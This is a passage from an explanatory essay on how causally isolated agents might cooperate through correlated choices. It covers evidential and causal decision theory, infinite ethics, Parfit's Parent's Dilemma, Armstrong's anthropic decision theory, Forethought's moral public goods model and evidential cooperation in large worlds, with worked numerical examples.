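A well-informed agent may still have correlations with other agents, because not all evidence removes them. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden distinguishes evidence that predictably shrinks an agent's estimates of its influence from evidence that leaves them the same on average. Seeing what another agent has done is of the first kind, because your own choice is then no longer evidence about it.

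He gives an example of evidence that leaves them the same. Alice thinks she has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, meaning that if she does something, Bob is 50 percentage points more likely to do the corresponding thing. By pressing a button, she can learn whether her influence is 1 or 0. She thinks these are equally likely, so on average she still expects it to be 0.5.

This kind of evidence can be valuable. Suppose Whiff thinks there is a 20% chance that Poof is an exact copy, and otherwise expects Poof to push with probability 30%. Pushing has an expected value of 4.4 and not pushing has 4.56, so Whiff shouldn't push. Suppose instead that both agents will learn whether they are copies before they choose. If they are, both push and get 10. If they aren't, Whiff doesn't push and gets 4.2 on average. Whiff's expected value is then 5.36, so the information is worth 0.8 units. Finnveden reaches the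 same general conclusion, that evidential agents will give up a small enough amount of value to get evidence that could change whether co-operating is worthwhile.

The agents have to be careful about what else they learn. In Finnveden's analysis, an agent choosing how its later self will act wouldn't want that later self to take the earlier choice into account when judging its influence, because this would predictably destroy the correlation. It would do better to decide in advance how to respond to each thing it might discover. The analysis assumes that the agents can't observe or predict each other's choices, which is roughly the position of isolated civilisations.

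### What if there are infinitely many?

MacAskill and colleagues note that, according to several leading cosmological theories, the universe is infinite. If every physically possible arrangement of matter also occurs in infinitely many regions, infinitely many exact copies of you are making the same choice as you, so nobody needs to estimate whether there are enough of them.

But the total value of an infinite universe may be undefined. Suppose it contains infinitely many lives worth +1 and infinitely many worth −1. We can count two good lives for every bad one without running out of either, and the running total then rises without limit. If we instead count two bad lives for every good one, the total falls without limit. Both counts include the same lives, and nothing about the lives determines which order to use.

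Even if every life is good, one agent seems unable to change the total value, because infinity plus ten is still infinity. Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) discusses the idea that an agent might think of itself as choosing for a class of similar agents. In the medical version of Newcomb's problem, the choice would then be between ten doses and one dose in each of infinitely many places. This makes the difference infinite, but that alone doesn't solve the problem, because in standard arithmetic ten times infinity is no larger than infinity.

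One remedy is to use hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If *H* is an infinite hyperreal, 10*H* is greater than *H*. A second remedy is to compare growing regions of space. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed that one world is better than another if it contains more value in every sufficiently large region centred on the agent. Frank Arntzenius adapted this rule to acts by replacing value with expected value.

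Arntzenius's rule strengthens the wager. If agents who choose alike stay in the majority as the region expands, EDT's stakes grow without limit while CDT's stay the same. The wager therefore works for any credence in EDT above zero and any finite exchange rate between the two theories' values. People who thought that the finite wager gave too much weight to tiny probabilities will object even more strongly to this version.

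The rule also conflicts with the principle that an outcome is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Rearranging the same people in space without changing anyone's welfare makes an outcome neither better nor worse by that principle, but it can change which people a growing region reaches first. Amanda Askell showed that anyone who accepts the principle and some other plausible assumptions must also accept that many infinite worlds are incomparable. MacAskill and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to people who want to avoid widespread incomparability.

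Centring the regions on the agent also makes the value depend on where the agent is, so the value isn't impartial. Suppose a change gives 1 unit to every civilisation to the right of some point in an endless row and takes 1 unit from every civilisation to the left. For a civilisation ten places to the right of that point, every large region centred on itself contains a net gain of 20. For one ten places to the left, every such region contains a net loss of 20. The two civilisations follow the same rule and know the same facts, but they disagree about whether the change is an improvement.

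Philosophers haven't agreed on a replacement for the ordinary sum. *Infinite aggregation* (2021), a doctoral dissertation, argues that theories that add up value can be extended to infinite worlds and needn't be abandoned. But agents with a separable value can sometimes do without a total. If each civilisation does what is best in its own region, no other joint plan gives any region more value. The civilisations can therefore call this plan the best without adding up value or agreeing on a centre.

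Some of the non-separable values also become simple in such a universe. If all that matters is that at least one civilisation survives, decisions made here make no difference, because infinitely many civilisations will survive anyway. If duplicates add no value, writing a symphony adds nothing, because every symphony a civilisation could write already exists somewhere else.

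## What changes when agents also value something of their own?

Even exact copies can want different things if each cares only about its own survival, because each copy's "me" refers to a different person. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) compares such copies to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. If each named the country instead of saying "my country", the difference would be obvious.

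If isolated agents care only about what happens to themselves, they have nothing to coordinate. Nobody elsewhere can help or harm them, so each should look after itself. A problem arises when an agent can do something in its own region that affects how well another agent's private aim is met.

### The Parent's Dilemma

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines two strangers who can't communicate, each with four children in mortal danger. Each parent can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. We can make the parents causally isolated by supposing that they left on different ships, and that a mix-up put three of each parent's children on the other's ship. The first number in each cell is how many of your children survive, and the second is how many of the other parent's do.

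| | Other parent saves one of their own | Other parent saves three of yours |
|---|---|---|
| You save one of your own | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| You save three of theirs | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Whatever the other parent does, one more of your children survives if you save your own. But if both parents reason this way, they save two children when they could have saved six. Parents who wanted as many children as possible to survive, no matter whose, would each save three.

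Parfit concludes that common-sense morality is directly collectively self-defeating because it tells parents to give priority to their own children. If everyone follows it successfully, everyone's children do worse than if nobody had. He says such cases can occur when agents have different aims, each agent's success depends partly on what the others do, and no agent's act affects what the others do. Isolated agents always meet the last condition.

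Parfit doesn't think this result refutes every agent-relative theory. A defender of the self-interest theory can reply that it is only about what each individual should do, and that it succeeds at that level. Parfit thinks a defender of a moral theory can't make the same reply, because on most views morality is a code for everyone and has to cover how we should all act.

### Parfit's revision

His remedy is that when a morality defeats itself in this way, everyone should ideally do what would better achieve the aims it gives each of them. Both parents should therefore save three children. Since some people won't comply, he adds that each person should contribute if they believe there will be at least *k* contributors, where *k* is the smallest number who can better achieve their own aims than if nobody had contributed.

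For example, suppose twenty families each have one unit to spend. A unit spent at home is worth 1 to a family's own children, and a unit paid into a common fund is worth 0.2 to the children of every family. With six contributors, each contributor's children get 1.2, which is more than the 1 they would get with no fund, so *k* is six. But if one of the six withdrew, his children would get 2. Love for his children therefore gives him no reason to contribute, which is why Parfit thinks morality has to require it.

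If the two parents could talk, ordinary morality would already lead them to cooperate. Each could promise to save three of the other's children on condition that the other promised the same, and that promise would be the best thing either could do for their own children. Under Parfit's revision, parents who can't communicate should do what they would have promised.

He also discusses a simpler revision, in which everyone's aims become common aims. The parents would then be playing a common-payoff game. But he doesn't think his argument supports this revision, because some people, such as the rich and powerful, might achieve their own aims less well under it. His own revision applies only where every member of the group would gain.

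Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, denies that self-defeat is in itself a reason to reject a theory. He agrees with Parfit that a theory can consistently require one thing of each agent and another of the group, but argues that only the first requirement can guide anyone's action, since an agent who follows the best group plan regardless ignores what she knows about the others. The main remaining dispute is over Parfit's claim about the purpose of morality, because someone who thinks a moral code has to work when everyone follows it will still want to revise one that doesn't.

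### A ranking of one's own

The same problem affects agent-relative consequentialism. On this view, each agent should bring about the best available outcome, but the ranking of outcomes differs between agents. The view can explain why you shouldn't kill one innocent person even to stop others from killing several, because a killing by you is especially bad relative to you.

Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau objected to this view in *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better* (2019). They argued that a moral theory must never give every agent more reason to prefer a world where all act wrongly to one where all act rightly. Hammerton retells their example in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (2020). Charlie and Debbie each have a desire to kill that will lead each of them to kill three children. Each has one dose of a drug, which prevents one killing if they take it themselves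 and two if they give it to the other. The table shows how many children Debbie kills, then how many Charlie kills.

| | Charlie treats himself | Charlie treats Debbie |
|---|---|---|
| Debbie treats herself | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Debbie treats Charlie | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each agent ranks outcomes by how few children they themselves kill, each should take the drug. Each will then kill two children, whereas each would have killed only one if both had acted wrongly.

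Hammerton replies that this is Parfit's problem in slightly different words, or close enough that the same solution works. A consequentialist can't add a separate duty to cooperate, so Hammerton builds cooperation into each agent's ranking of outcomes. In cases like this one, each agent ranks the outcome in which everyone cooperates highest. If only some people cooperate, an agent ranks all outcomes in which it is one of at least *k* cooperators above all those in which it isn't.

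Hammerton argues that this repair is not ad hoc, because it corrects a mistake Parfit had identified, which is to consider the effects of single acts while ignoring what people do together. He also cites several philosophers who think common-sense morality already contains rules that prevent it from defeating itself. If they are right, it needs no repair. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, also rejects Parfit's claim that common-sense morality fails in its own terms.

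The new ranking makes cooperation stable but doesn't ensure it. Debbie should now treat Charlie if he is going to treat her. If he is going to treat himself, she should still treat herself, because otherwise she will kill three children. Treating each other and treating themselves are both equilibria, so the Prisoner's Dilemma has become a problem like Whiff and Poof's, where each needs to know what the other will do.

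### Will the others comply?

Parfit's threshold raises the same difficulty for isolated agents, who can't find out how many others will contribute. His rule depends on what a parent believes, but it doesn't specify how confident she has to be. One extension compares joining with nobody cooperating. If the other parent saves three with probability *p*, a parent who also saves three can expect 3*p* of her own children to survive. If neither cooperates, one will. On this test she should join when *p* is greater than 1/3. But two parents who each put the other's probability of cooperating below 1/3 will both hold back, like Whiff and Poof.

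The problem is much worse when a plan needs everybody. Fullhart imagines 100,000 people living under a dictatorship that controls them through electronic bracelets. The bracelets stop working for a few minutes, and nobody has time to communicate. If everyone removes their bracelet, they can overthrow the regime. If anyone keeps theirs on, the revolt will fail and the regime will torture and execute those who removed theirs. Even if each person independently has a 99.99% chance of removing their bracelet, the chance that everyone does is about 1 in 22,000. Fullhart concludes that each person should keep their bracelet on.

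Correlated agents have some evidence about compliance. Suppose the other parent will match your choice with probability *r*, whichever choice you make. If you save three, you can expect 3*r* of your own children to survive. If you save one, you can expect

*r* + 4(1 − *r*) = 4 − 3*r*.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should save three when *r* is greater than 2/3. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should save your own child even if the other parent is an exact copy of you.

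Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends this kind of cooperation to agents who aren't identical. He defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of choices two agents could make. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true when both agents believe it. "We will both choose the same way" is self-confirming for the parents, because if both believe it, both will save three. "We will choose opposite ways" isn't, because if both believe it, each will save one of their own, and so they will choose the same way.

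An agent who follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. Armstrong points out that a common ancestor would want all its descendants to accept such linkings, so settlers could teach their children to accept them. Strangers could also follow the theory, but each would need reason to think the other did. Armstrong recommends the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains and doesn't claim that it is the ideal theory of rational choice.

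### A ticket that pays on tails

Armstrong designed the theory for agents who may not know how many of them exist. In one case, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one agent if it lands heads, or two identical agents in separate rooms if it lands tails. The agents don't learn the result, but each can buy a ticket for *x* that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most an agent should pay?

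Thirders and halfers disagree about how likely tails is. Armstrong avoids that question by asking which policy the agents would want them all to follow, given only that the coin was fair. The answer depends on what the agents value.

Suppose they want the total welfare to be as high as possible. If they all buy tickets, two agents each gain 1 − *x* on tails, and one agent loses *x* on heads. The expected total is

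½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2,

which is positive if *x* is less than 2/3. If the agents want the highest average instead, the gain on tails is only 1 − *x*, however many agents share in it. The expected average is

½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*,

so they should pay at most 1/2. Agents who value the total therefore bet as thirders would, and agents who value the average bet as halfers would, although all of them use the same odds for the coin.

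If the average also includes other people, its defenders should pay more. When there are Ω others, the highest price is

2(1 + Ω) / (4 + 3Ω).

This is 1/2 when there is nobody else, about 0.65 when there are ten others, and almost 2/3 when there are very many. Tarsney and Thomas proved this convergence for average utilitarians.

### What should a selfish agent pay?

Armstrong finds selfishness harder to define than altruism. He calls the two possible agents Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and supposes that on heads the machine is equally likely to create either. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about herself, so a world with only Snow White is worth nothing to her. A psychologically selfish Beauty also cares about Snow White in that world, because Snow White is then the only person with Beauty's psychology. On tails, either kind of Beauty cares only about herself.

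| World | Chance | Value to a physically selfish Beauty | Value to a psychologically selfish Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |

The expected value of buying is ½ − ¾*x* for the physically selfish Beauty, so she should pay up to 2/3. For the psychologically selfish Beauty, the expected value is ½ − *x*, so she should pay up to 1/2.

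Armstrong reaches these answers by assuming that agents should choose alike in any two situations that offer the same possible joint choices with the same payoffs. A causal decision theorist could object that treating the agents' choices as joint already assumes evidential decision theory. Armstrong replies that selfish agents would all want others to follow this principle, so they could regard it as a deal. But this doesn't explain why a selfish agent should keep her side of the deal when nobody can enforce it.

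Another objection is that a psychologically selfish Beauty can lose money, and never gain any, by betting before she learns which room she is in. The machine uses the first room whichever way the coin lands, and the second only on tails. Suppose she pays 1/2 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. If she then learns that she is in the second room, the ticket is worthless. If she learns that she is in the first, she may reason that the coin was fair and that someone would have been there either way, and sell the ticket back for 1/2.

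She can avoid the loss by valuing the ticket at 2/3 once she knows that she is in the first room, but that seems too high a price for a bet on a fair coin. The physically selfish Beauty has no reason to sell at a loss, because the ticket is worth 1/3 to her at first and 1/2 if she learns that she is in the first room. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable concept, and thinks agents who could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so.

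### A good that everyone values a little

Many agents are partly selfish and partly impartial. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) models such people. In its model, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. They value their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, and other people's simulations hardly at all.

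Let *yᵢ* be the number of galaxies that person *i* devotes to their own good, and *G* the number that everyone together devotes to the shared good. The value to person *i* is

*Uᵢ* = *yᵢ* + *G*/1,000.

| Who funds the shared good | Value to you |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 |
| Only you | 0.001 |
| Everyone | 1,000 |
| Everyone except you | 1,000.999 |

If everyone funds the shared good, each person is a thousand times better off by their own values than if nobody does. But whatever the others do, you lose 1 by giving up your simulations and gain only 0.001 from your own contribution. Everyone therefore has a reason to free-ride, which means letting others fund a good that benefits you too. Forethought calls such goods moral public goods because people want them to exist for moral reasons, whoever funds them.

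The shared value in this model is separable, so people who cared only about that value would have nothing to coordinate. But when a million people also have private aims, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

People who can communicate can solve the problem with taxes, which Forethought thinks is currently the best method. Voluntary contracts are less reliable. Suppose 1,000 people value the shared good 1% as much as their own, and a contract requires each signatory to contribute a dollar if at least 900 people sign. If everyone is equally likely to sign, they are in equilibrium when each signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract then takes effect only about a third of the time.

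Isolated agents can't tax each other or check who has contributed. Before parting, they could agree to fund the shared good, but each would then have a reason to break the agreement, which settlers who share only an impartial value would not.

### When correlation makes the shared good worth funding

Correlated choice reduces the incentive to free-ride, because a person who keeps her galaxy for herself has evidence that people who reason as she does will do the same. Suppose each of the other 999,999 owners reasons exactly as you do with probability *b*, and otherwise chooses independently. Under EDT, your own good is worth 1 and the shared good is worth

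(1 + 999,999*b*)/1,000.

The shared good is better than your own if *b* is greater than about 0.1%, and worth about ten times as much if *b* is 1%. When agents also value something of their own, correlation can change how they rank their options, because it multiplies only the shared good. It didn't change the ranking for agents who cared only about a separable impartial value.

Under CDT, each owner should still free-ride. Forethought presents the evidential argument as part of the case for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

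In a large universe, other agents might also produce things that serve your private aim. Let *A* be the number of agents who value the shared good, and *B* the number who would produce your private good if they pursued their own. Count yourself in both, and weight everyone else by their correlation with you. If a unit of the shared good is worth *m* times as much to you as a unit of your private good, you should fund the shared good when

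*A*/*B* > 1/*m*.

In Forethought's example, *m* is 1/1,000, so the ratio has to be greater than 1,000.

This ratio depends on how self-regarding you are. If you care only about yourself, exact copies of you add to *A* but not to *B*, because you don't value their pleasures. If you also value simulations of anyone exactly like you, your copies add to both. A more narrowly selfish person can therefore have a stronger evidential reason to fund the shared good.

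### How far does the result depend on the assumptions?

The model assumes that a second galaxy of either good is worth as much as the first. Forethought also tries a version in which people spend money on basic comforts, whose value levels off. Ten billion people have $10,000 each. If one of them spends *x* dollars on comforts and *y* on a private good, and everyone together spends *G* on the shared good, the value to that person is

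√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*G*.

If they act separately, each person spends $400 on comforts, $9,600 on the private good and nothing on the shared good. If they all coordinate, the others match each dollar a person gives to the shared good, bringing the total to ten billion dollars. That total is worth 0.05 to that person, twice as much as a dollar spent on the private good. Each person then spends $100 on comforts and $9,900 on the shared good.

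If an agent can completely satisfy its private aim, coordination may hardly matter. A civilisation that wants only one planet's worth of resources for itself will spend the rest of its galaxy on the shared good, even if it expects nobody else to contribute. But Forethought suspects that very rich agents would soon satisfy all such limited desires, so any unlimited desires would determine most of their spending.

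Correlation also makes no difference to people who always give a fixed share of their resources. Suppose someone spends *x* on a private good and *g* on a shared one, and values the combination at *x*⁰·⁹*g*⁰·¹. She will give 10% to the shared good. If correlated giving multiplies her gift by *M*, it multiplies the value of every split by *M*⁰·¹, so 10% is still best. Forethought thinks many people behave like this today, since they rarely give a larger share of their income when they learn that charities are more effective than they thought. Forethought also notes that one way to derive this behaviour is as a bargain between a selfish and a moral part of the same person, and that this bargain counts only what that person gives. The aim is then agent-relative, because it is that she herself gives, and other people's gifts don't achieve it.

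Weak correlation is less of a problem if there are enough agents. If *b* is one in 10,000, a million owners are too few, but a little over ten million would be enough. Because the model is linear, only the average correlation matters, whereas Hayward's graduates also needed to know how it was distributed. Forethought suggests that each dollar moved to the shared good might be matched by more than 10³⁰ dollars elsewhere, but no one has measured either that figure or *b*.

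Even if joint funding is worthwhile, agents may not choose the good that everybody values. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a unit of simulations at 1, a unit of national benefit at 0.01 and a unit of the universal good at 0.0001. Of the world's ten billion people, one billion belong to the same nation and share this concern for it. Joint funding multiplies a unit of national benefit by one billion, making it worth 10 million to the nationalist. It multiplies a unit of the universal good by ten billion, but that is worth only 1 million, so the nationalist should join the smaller group.

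Writers at Forethought disagree about how closely values and decision procedures are correlated. People who reason as you do may have had a similar upbringing, which could also have given them similar private aims. If so, *B* grows along with *A*, and adding more agents doesn't improve the ratio. In the original example, you should fund the shared good only if fewer than one in 1,000 of the agents correlated with you, weighted by correlation, would also serve your private aim. But there are vastly many possible private aims, and agents could learn the same way of reasoning without sharing any of them.

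This disagreement doesn't affect someone whose private aim is only her own pleasure, because no distant agent can provide it and *B* is always 1. It matters much more for someone who wants her culture to flourish wherever it exists. If most of the agents who reason as she does also belong to that culture, she should spend her galaxy on it, however many such agents there are.

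## What changes when value is subjective and the agents' aims differ?

Agents can disagree about what should happen even if none of them wants anything for itself. For example, one may want more music in the universe and another less. There is more room for compromise if one civilisation wants music and another wants mathematics, because each may be able to help the other while giving up little of what it wants. Isolated civilisations can't arrange this by talking, but they only need to arrange it if their aims differ.

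### Would distant agents come to share a value?

Value is objective if what is good doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Two civilisations could then discover the same value separately, just as both could discover that there is no largest prime number. But each would also have to care about what it discovered. Suppose each civilisation independently has an 80% chance of discovering what is good and, if it does, an 80% chance of being moved by it. Each then has a 64% chance of pursuing the good, and the chance that both do is only 41%. Even then their aims might differ, because the truth about value could be agent-relative.

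Reasoning well doesn't guarantee good aims. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, imagines 20 pure sadists playing a game in which the prizes are hours spent torturing someone. Each can take some hours for himself or give a larger total to the others. If they think alike, each best achieves his own aims by cooperating, although this produces more torture. A decision theory concerns how to achieve one's aims, so all 20 could adopt the correct one without becoming any kinder.

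If value is subjective, distant agents may still care about the same things, because similar origins could give them similar attitudes. Wings evolved separately in birds and bats, as did camera-like eyes in vertebrates and octopuses, because these animals faced similar problems. Species that live in groups also face similar problems, so many of them might evolve sympathy or a dislike of cheating. Reflection might then make the agents' values more alike. People tend to move towards the moral views of those who have thought longer and harder, which suggests that reflection leads in a common direction.

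Agreement among humans is weak evidence that distant civilisations would agree, because humans share ancestry and learn from each other. Civilisations might also converge on useful rules without converging on ultimate aims. A society devoted to music and one devoted to mathematics both need to prevent theft, and both might recognise "stealing is bad" as the Schelling answer, but they would use a galaxy's resources for different things.

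Even civilisations with nearly the same values may want very different universes. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile: an agent with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the universe with endless repetitions of one perfect experience. Oesterheld thinks values are less fragile than that, since a dull but happy universe would still be far better than one full of suffering. But he doubts that good reasoners will end up with the same values. He points out that Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik agree that decision theory should take account of more than what an act causes, yet differ significantly in their values.

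If all agents' aims converged completely, they would have nothing to trade, though they might still need to coordinate. Agents whose aims haven't converged may find it worthwhile to act as if they had. Oesterheld gives the example of an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who keeps her own aims but behaves like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment.

### Two aims and two regions

Suppose agent 1 values only good X and agent 2 values only good Y, and neither cares where the goods are. Region 1, where agent 1 lives, can produce either 6 units of X or 10 of Y. Region 2, where agent 2 lives, can produce either 10 of X or 6 of Y. So each region is better at producing what the other agent wants. The first number in each cell is the total amount of X, and the second is the total of Y.

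| | Agent 2 makes X | Agent 2 makes Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 makes Y | 10, 10 | 0, 16 |
| Agent 1 makes X | 16, 0 | 6, 6 |

Each agent gets 6 if both serve their own aims, and 10 if both serve each other's. But an agent that serves its own aim while the other helps it gets 16, and the other gets nothing. The two agents therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma even though both are entirely impartial.

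According to causal decision theory (CDT), each agent should serve its own aim, because that adds 6 units of what it values whatever the other does. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the answer depends on how likely the agents are to match. Suppose the other agent makes the corresponding choice with probability *q*, whether you help or not. Helping is then worth 10*q* to you, and serving your own aim is worth

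6*q* + 16(1 − *q*) = 16 − 10*q*.

Helping is better only if *q* is greater than 0.8. Strangers would rarely have reason to be so confident, but the threshold falls if help is worth more. If each region could produce 100 units of what the other agent wants, a *q* of just over 0.53 would be enough.

### How does evidential cooperation in large worlds work?

A large universe makes the required correlation much smaller. Suppose *M* other agents have agent 1's aim and live in regions like region 1, and another *M* have agent 2's aim and live in regions like region 2. With probability *b*, each of them reasons exactly as agent 1 does, and otherwise chooses independently.

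If agent 1 helps, it gives up 6 units of X. On average, *bM* others with the same aim each give up 6 units too, while *bM* agents with the other aim each produce 10 units of X. Under EDT, helping is better when

10*bM* > 6(1 + *bM*),

which means that *bM* has to be greater than 1.5. If *b* is only 1%, it is enough for *M* to be greater than 150.

This is the idea behind evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Oesterheld introduced under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality". Besides a decision theory that takes such evidence into account, it needs several premises:

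1. The universe contains very many agents.
2. Your choice is evidence about the choices of some agents whose aims differ from yours.
3. Those agents care about what happens in distant regions, including yours.
4. You can find out roughly what they want, or leave the task to successors who can.
5. You can promote their aims, and everyone gains if everyone does this.

An agent can benefit from cooperating even if those it helps can't help it in return. Oesterheld describes a long line of players who think alike and don't know their places in it. Each can keep $2 or give $5 to players further down the line. Nobody can repay a gift, but a player who gives has evidence that those ahead of her gave too. Similarly, a civilisation might help one distant agent and benefit from another's choice.

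The players' ignorance of their places matters. If they know their places, the first player knows that nobody is ahead of her, so she has no reason to give. The second can work out that the first will keep her $2, so he has no reason to give either, and the same reasoning applies to every later player. Oesterheld suggests that they could avoid this by committing to give before they learn their places.

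An agent also doesn't need to check whether others have helped. In ordinary cooperation, an agent can benefit from appearing helpful without helping, but other agents can't see what an isolated agent does. If an agent makes only a half-hearted effort, that is evidence that agents who think like it are doing the same. It can safely avoid helping agents who wouldn't cooperate in its position, since no cooperator loses anything as a result. Oesterheld warns against stricter rules about whom to help, because other agents might adopt similar rules that exclude the agent itself.

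In acausal trade, each agent normally models the other and helps only if it predicts that the other will help in return. Agent 1 would produce Y only if it predicted that agent 2 would produce X. But to predict agent 2, it has to predict agent 2's prediction of agent 1, and so on without end. Oesterheld notes that computer programs that know each other's code can sometimes avoid this regress. Agents who practise ECL avoid it by relying on an existing similarity. They don't need a detailed model of any particular partner, though they do need some idea of what distant agents want.

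### Why one weighted sum?

Once agents decide to take each other's aims into account, they have to decide how much weight to give them. Oesterheld argues that they will gain most if they all maximise the same weighted sum. In the example with two regions, this would be

*W* = *λX* + (1 − *λ*)*Y*,

where *λ* is the weight on X. Region 1 should produce Y if 10(1 − *λ*) is greater than 6*λ*, so if *λ* is below 0.625. Region 2 should produce X if *λ* is above 0.375. With any weight between these two, both agents help and each gets 10.

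If each agent gives 70% of the weight to its own aim, agent 1 still produces X and agent 2 still produces Y, so each gets only 6. Both would gain by moving their weights closer together.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports using a sum. Suppose the agents and the compromise each rank uncertain prospects by expected value, and the compromise ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every agent does. The compromise must then be equivalent to a weighted sum of the agents' values.

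If each agent's own aim is separable, such a sum is too, and each civilisation can maximise its own region's contribution without predicting the others' choices. This can fail if even one participant's aim is not separable. Suppose one agent wants the universe to contain at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis and sees no value in further ones. The other participants then have to coordinate on who will look for it, even if their own aims are separable.

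### Could whole universes specialise?

Some physical theories imply there are many universes with different laws. These universes might differ far more than galaxies do in what they can produce. If all their inhabitants cooperated, those in each universe could specialise in what it was relatively good at producing. Our universe might then end up full of something few people here want, while another produced what we value far more efficiently than we could.

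Specialising can benefit everyone even if one region is better at producing everything. Suppose region 2 becomes ten times as productive, so that it can produce 100 units of X or 60 of Y. Region 1 can still produce 6 of X or 10 of Y. Agent 1 now produces only Y, and agent 2 uses a fraction *f* of its region for X. The totals are

*X* = 100*f* and *Y* = 70 − 60*f*.

If each agent served only its own aim, agent 1 would get 6 and agent 2 would get 60. Both do better by cooperating when *f* is between 6% and about 16.7%.

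With equal weights, region 2 would instead produce only X, because a unit of its resources yields more X than Y. Agent 2 would then get only the 10 units of Y from region 1, when it could have had 60 without cooperating. If *λ* is exactly 0.375, both uses of region 2's resources add equally to the sum, so maximising it doesn't determine *f*.

### Who sets the weights?

Choosing the weights is itself a coordination problem. Suppose two principles for setting them seem equally reasonable, and one gives X 70% of the weight while the other gives it 30%. In the original example, the agents' choices lead to these results.

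| | Agent 2 gives X 70% | Agent 2 gives X 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 gives X 70% | 16, 0 | 6, 6 |
| Agent 1 gives X 30% | 10, 10 | 0, 16 |

If both adopt the same principle, one of them gets nothing. If they adopt different principles, they may happen to help each other, or they may get no more than if they had never tried to cooperate. Equal weights would give each of them 10, but "equal" has a clear meaning only if X and Y have a common unit. If Agent 2 counted Y in units a hundredth of the size, it would make the same choices when acting alone, but an unweighted sum would count Y a hundred times as much.

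One common solution is to rescale each agent's values so that its worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. Oesterheld objects that some agents would then do better by not taking part. If a millionaire and a beggar had equal weight, the millionaire might spend half her resources on the beggar's aims and get little in return. Oesterheld prefers weights that give every participant the same expected gain, though he admits this still requires comparing gains between agents. He also notes that such weights don't always exist, as when maximising the sum would mean putting all of region 2 to a single use.

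Suitable weights can also change as agents learn more. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will share a distant machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, and they don't yet know which. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Each can send one portion to itself or 1.2 portions to the other. Suppose the flavours are equally likely, and a portion is worth 2 to the agent who prefers that flavour and 1 to the other.

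If each agent keeps its own cake, each gets a value of 1.5 on average. If all the cake goes to whoever likes the flavour more, that agent receives 2.2 portions worth 4.4, so each gets 2.2 on average. But when the machine turns out to make vanilla, the strawberry lover has to send away all its cake and gets nothing. If they then reset the weights so that both gain, each sends its cake to the other, and the average falls to 1.8. Both would prefer to settle the weights beforehand and keep to them, although one will regret it.

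Agents who already share a value avoid these problems because they don't have to decide how to weigh one agent's aim against another's, though they may disagree about which plan would best promote that value. If there is an objective truth about how much X is worth compared with Y, civilisations that know it and care about it avoid the problems too. If value is subjective, there is no such truth to settle how to weigh X against Y.

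### Treutlein's bargaining model

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the choice of compromise as a bargaining problem with incomplete information. Agents' uncertainty about each other's values and situations can make cooperation not worthwhile, even if they reason identically. For example, suppose agent 1 thinks there is a 50% chance that region 2 contains anyone. Helping is then worth 5 on average, less than the 6 agent 1 could get by serving its own aim.

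Treutlein argues against choosing the compromise indirectly, by rescaling everyone's values. He suggests that the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, could be a focal point. It starts from what each agent would get without a deal and maximises the product of their gains. If region 2 is ten times as productive, the product is

(100*f* − 6)(10 − 60*f*),

which is highest when *f* is about 11.3%. Agent 1 then gets about 11.3 and agent 2 gets 63.2. If agent 2 counted Y in smaller units, the product would rise in the same proportion for every value of *f*, so the solution would stay the same.

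This is one reason to expect strangers to find the solution natural, but they might find other rules natural too. For example, a rule that made the two gains equal would set *f* at 10%. The agents also need to agree on what would have happened without a deal, which isolated agents can't observe.

Treutlein also needs a kind of equilibrium that allows for correlated choices, so he uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium. In this equilibrium, an agent's expected value given any act they actually choose is at least as high as their expected value given any alternative. The definition treats acts that never happen as if they happened very rarely.

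In the original two-region example, suppose both agents almost always help, and on the rare occasions when one doesn't, the other doesn't either. An agent who helps expects 10 and one who doesn't expects 6, so this pattern is a dependency equilibrium. Suppose instead that both agents almost always serve their own aims, and a rare helper gets no help in return. An agent who helps then expects 0 and one who doesn't expects 6, so this pattern is a dependency equilibrium too. Treutlein proves that the Nash bargaining solution is a dependency equilibrium, but agents could be in a worse one.

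Treutlein identifies another difficulty, which is that some of the agents can sometimes do better by leaving the compromise and cooperating only with each other. For example, suppose three agents have different aims:

- Agents 1 and 2 can each use their region to produce 6 units of what they want themselves, or 10 of what either of the others wants.
- Agent 3 can produce only 1 unit for itself, or 2 for either of the others.
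- All three can divide their resources.

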